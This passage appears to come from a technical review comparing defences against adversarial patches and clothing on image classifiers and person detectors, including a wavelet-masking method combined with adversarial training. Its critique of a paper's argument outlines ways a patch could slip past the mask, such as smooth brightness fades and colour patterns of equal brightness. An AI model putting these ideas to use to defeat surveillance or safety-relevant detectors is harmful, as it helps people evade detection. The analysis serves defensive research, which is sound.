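The ranking of the defences depends heavily on the attack. PatchZero was the best of the existing defences under the standard attack but the second worst under the adaptive one. Adversarial training and SAC performed almost equally well under the adaptive attack. DIFFender did better than both but lost about 8 points of clean accuracy.

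This comparison used a weak version of adversarial training. Yang and colleagues gave each training patch 10 gradient steps of 2 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, so no pixel could move more than 20 from its starting value. Wu and colleagues had used 50 steps in their best-known tests. The weak training may also partly explain the poor result on face recognition, where the strongest attack to impersonate another person succeeded 96.6% of the time against adversarial training. Against SAC, the rate was 51.7% with a patch detector trained on adversarial patches and 67.7% with one trained on random noise.

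Yang's own defence, which moves the camera and combines views from several angles, did best. But the group had to design separate adaptive attacks for it, so its lead is less certain than the gaps between the other methods. It also needs a camera that can move, such as one on a robot, which rules out most fixed security cameras.

### Masking with wavelets

The clearest evidence on combining the two approaches comes from *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026). Its method, Adversarial Spectrum Defense, blurs areas with unusually strong detail, then passes the image to an adversarially trained object detector.

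To measure detail, the method converts the picture to greyscale and divides it into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. If a block has $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row, the Haar wavelet, the simplest kind, gives three differences:

$$h = \tfrac12(b+d-a-c), \qquad v = \tfrac12(c+d-a-b), \qquad g = \tfrac12(a+d-b-c)$$

The strength of the detail is $D = \sqrt{h^2+v^2+g^2}$. With black as 0 and white as 1, $D$ is 1 for a block with a black left column and a white right column, and 0 for a block of one shade. The method then replaces each block with the single number $(a+b+c+d)/2$ and repeats the calculation on the smaller picture to find coarser patterns.

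The method does this at up to three levels, averages the strengths over neighbouring blocks and marks those above a threshold. The threshold is 0.17 at the first level and doubles at each later level. The method then blurs everything it has marked at any level.

Coarse masking can blur out a distant person, so the system runs the object detector four times, on the original picture and on versions masked with one, two and three levels, and merges the boxes. This suits hiding attacks, since detecting the person in one version is enough. It could be a weakness against a patch that imitates an object, because the false object also needs to be detected in only one version, which could be the unmasked original. Zhang and colleagues tested the object detectors only on attacks that hide people.

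### Masking and training together

The system uses an existing Faster R-CNN model that was adversarially trained against faint changes to the whole picture, not against patches. These changes shift each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The next table gives AP for detecting people when the attacker knows the whole system. AdvTshirt is a patch on the shirt that covers a larger area than AdvPatch, and AdvTexture and AdvCaT are the clothing patterns.

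| Defence | Clean, % | AdvPatch, % | AdvTshirt, % | AdvTexture, % | AdvCaT, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.21 | 36.99 | 8.93 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Training only | 95.96 | 55.46 | 9.59 | 29.08 | 39.59 |
| Masking only | 96.34 | 58.78 | 60.16 | 15.86 | 4.71 |
| Both | 96.12 | 88.00 | 62.04 | 70.08 | 54.64 |

Combining masking with adversarial training worked far better than either alone against AdvPatch and AdvTexture. Against AdvTshirt, masking provided almost all the protection, and adversarial training alone had hardly any effect.

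Zhang's group tried three adaptive attacks with AdvPatch. One used the gradient of the whole system, another also penalised detail in the patch, and the third kept every pixel value between 0.415 and 0.585, a range too narrow to cross the thresholds. The third attack was the strongest against masking alone, producing the 58.78% in the table, but the weakest against the combined defence, where AP was 92.71%. The attack that penalised detail lowered AP to 88.00% against the combined defence.

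The combination also helped a second object detector, FCOS, raising its AP against AdvPatch from 30.54% with adversarial training alone to 77.52%. YOLOv8's AP rose from 38.32% to 60.49%, but its clean AP after adversarial training was only 66.25%.

The full system takes 2.5 times as long per picture as Faster R-CNN alone. Running the object detector only once, on the version masked with three levels, slows Faster R-CNN by only 3.6% and gives an AP of 78.91% against AdvPatch. With the full system, clean AP for people barely changed, but clean AP averaged over all 80 COCO object classes and several overlap thresholds fell from 37.4% to 34.9%.

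Adversarial training alone reached an AP of 99% or more on videos of people wearing real AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothing. The designers had optimised the clothing against an undefended model, so this shows only that such clothing transfers poorly to an adversarially trained one.

### Does evading the mask force small changes?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the mask and the object detector make up for each other's weaknesses. To evade the mask, an attacker must keep the detail weak, which supposedly limits the attack to small pixel changes that the detector has been trained against.

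The proof shows that small changes have weak detail. If no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the detail of the change at level $i$ is at most $2^i\varepsilon$. This does not establish the converse, that changes with weak detail are small.

A plain white rectangle on a black shirt is a counterexample. It changes every pixel it covers by 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 32 times the training limit of 8/255. According to the paper, an area of constant brightness has zero detail, so the rectangle has detail only at its edges. Blurring them leaves the rest of the rectangle in place.

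An attacker can use more than plain rectangles. If brightness changes steadily by $s$ per pixel, the detail is $s$, $4s$ and $16s$ at the three levels, and the thresholds are 0.17, 0.34 and 0.68. The third level sets the strictest limit, allowing $s$ up to 0.0425, so a patch can fade from black to white over about 24 pixels without crossing any threshold. The mask also doesn't use colour. Pure red and a medium green have the same brightness under the usual conversion to greyscale, so a pattern of the two has no detail. The group's attacks could in principle have found such patterns, but none of them varied colour while holding brightness constant.

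The narrow-range attack is a counterexample to the argument, since it evades the mask and changes a black shirt by at least 0.415, about 13 times the training limit. The trained model still resisted it, probably because the patch is essentially a grey rectangle with a faint pattern on top. A plain grey rectangle probably does little harm, and the model has learned to resist faint patterns. Resistance to faint patterns would not necessarily help against large areas of colour or gradual fades that are themselves adversarial.

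The measurements give a better reason to combine detection with adversarial training. Patches that the group optimised against the adversarially trained model had stronger detail than ordinary scenery at all six levels measured, while patches optimised against an ordinary model had about normal detail at the coarsest level. Adversarial training seems to force the attacker towards bolder patterns, which are easier for the mask to find. These results cover only the attacks the group tried, so they don't rule out a smooth patch that works.

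### What other patch detectors add

Zhang's group also put other defences in front of the same object detectors. The table gives AP for Faster R-CNN, again against an attacker who knows the defence.

| Added defence | AdvPatch, ordinary model, % | AdvPatch, trained model, % | AdvTshirt, ordinary model, % | AdvTshirt, trained model, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.99 | 55.46 | 8.93 | 9.59 |
| SAC | 57.72 | 55.46 | 35.53 | 9.01 |
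| Jedi | 64.40 | 72.04 | 27.36 | 30.17 |
| Localized Gradient Smoothing | 24.76 | 63.27 | 3.51 | 35.41 |
| NAPGuard | 47.00 | 82.13 | 10.86 | 36.84 |
| Wavelet masking | 58.78 | 88.00 | 60.16 | 62.04 |

Combining NAPGuard, Jedi or Localized Gradient Smoothing with adversarial training worked better than adversarial training alone. Localized Gradient Smoothing and NAPGuard gained the most from being used with an adversarially trained model, which fits the idea that such a model forces the attacker to use bolder patches.

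Adding SAC to adversarial training left AP against AdvPatch unchanged, which suggests that SAC did not mark the patches at all. Against AdvTshirt, SAC did much better with the ordinary model than with the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training therefore doesn't automatically strengthen a patch detector. Patches that fool the trained model may look too different from those SAC learned to recognise.

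Against clothing, most of these methods added little. Localized Gradient Smoothing was the main exception, raising AP against AdvTexture from 29.08% to 44.63%.

The exact figures may be unreliable. On the trained YOLOv8 model, AP against AdvTshirt was 43.50% without another defence but 22.20% with SAC. A patch detector that finds nothing should leave AP unchanged, and SAC didn't change the clean AP, so damage to ordinary pictures can't explain the drop. The attack on the model without SAC may have found a weaker patch. If so, some results could be too favourable by 20 points or more.

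Certified defences can also benefit from training on masked images rather than adversarial patches. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that double masking fails on German traffic signs unless the classifier is trained on masked signs. The method covers the training images with the same pairs of masks that the defence later uses, so the classifier learns to recognise signs with parts missing.

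### Which results can be compared

The next table collects the main comparisons. The last column is AP for object detection and, for classification, clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that failed. The attacker knew the defence in every row except those from Cosgrove's group.

| Experiment | Attacker's access | Defence | Clean, % | Attacked, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosgrove and colleagues, classifying vehicles, Sparse-RS | Queries only | Patch training | 96.0 | 23.6 |
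| | | CompNet | 98.2 | 80.5 |
| Cosgrove and colleagues, classifying signs, Sparse-RS | Queries only | Patch training | 95.5 | 19.7 |
| | | CompNet with ordinary network, threshold 0.95 | 93.0 | 22.5 |
| *Segment and Complete*, detecting COCO objects | Model and defence | Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 |
| | | SAC | 49.0 | 44.0 |
| Yang and colleagues, classifying 3D objects | Model and defence | Patch training | 87.3 | 35.2 |
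| | | SAC | 88.0 | 37.8 |
| | | DIFFender | 80.2 | 44.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, detecting people, AdvPatch | Model and defence | Small-perturbation training | 96.0 | 55.5 |
| | | Wavelet masking | 96.3 | 58.8 |
| | | Both | 96.1 | 88.0 |
| Li and colleagues, detecting people, AdvPatch | Model and defence | PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 |

In general, only rows from the same experiment are comparable. The CompNet's 80.5% and SAC's 44.0%, for example, come from different tasks, measures and attackers, so we can't use them to judge which defence is better.

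The last two experiments are an exception. They used the same type of object detector, the same photographs of people and the same basic attack. Their baselines also almost match, with AP at 37.3% in one and 36.99% in the other without a defence, and 47.0% in both with NAPGuard alone.

This allows a comparison with PBCAT, which trains on patches and faint perturbations together. Zhang and colleagues report an average lead of 21.73 points over earlier defences, but PBCAT was not among them. Their full system scores about 10 points higher than PBCAT against AdvPatch and AdvTexture and about 2 points lower against AdvCaT. The faster version of their wavelet defence scores 78.91% against AdvPatch, only about a point above PBCAT, which adds no running time. They did not test the wavelet mask in front of a model trained with PBCAT, a combination that might have the advantages of both.
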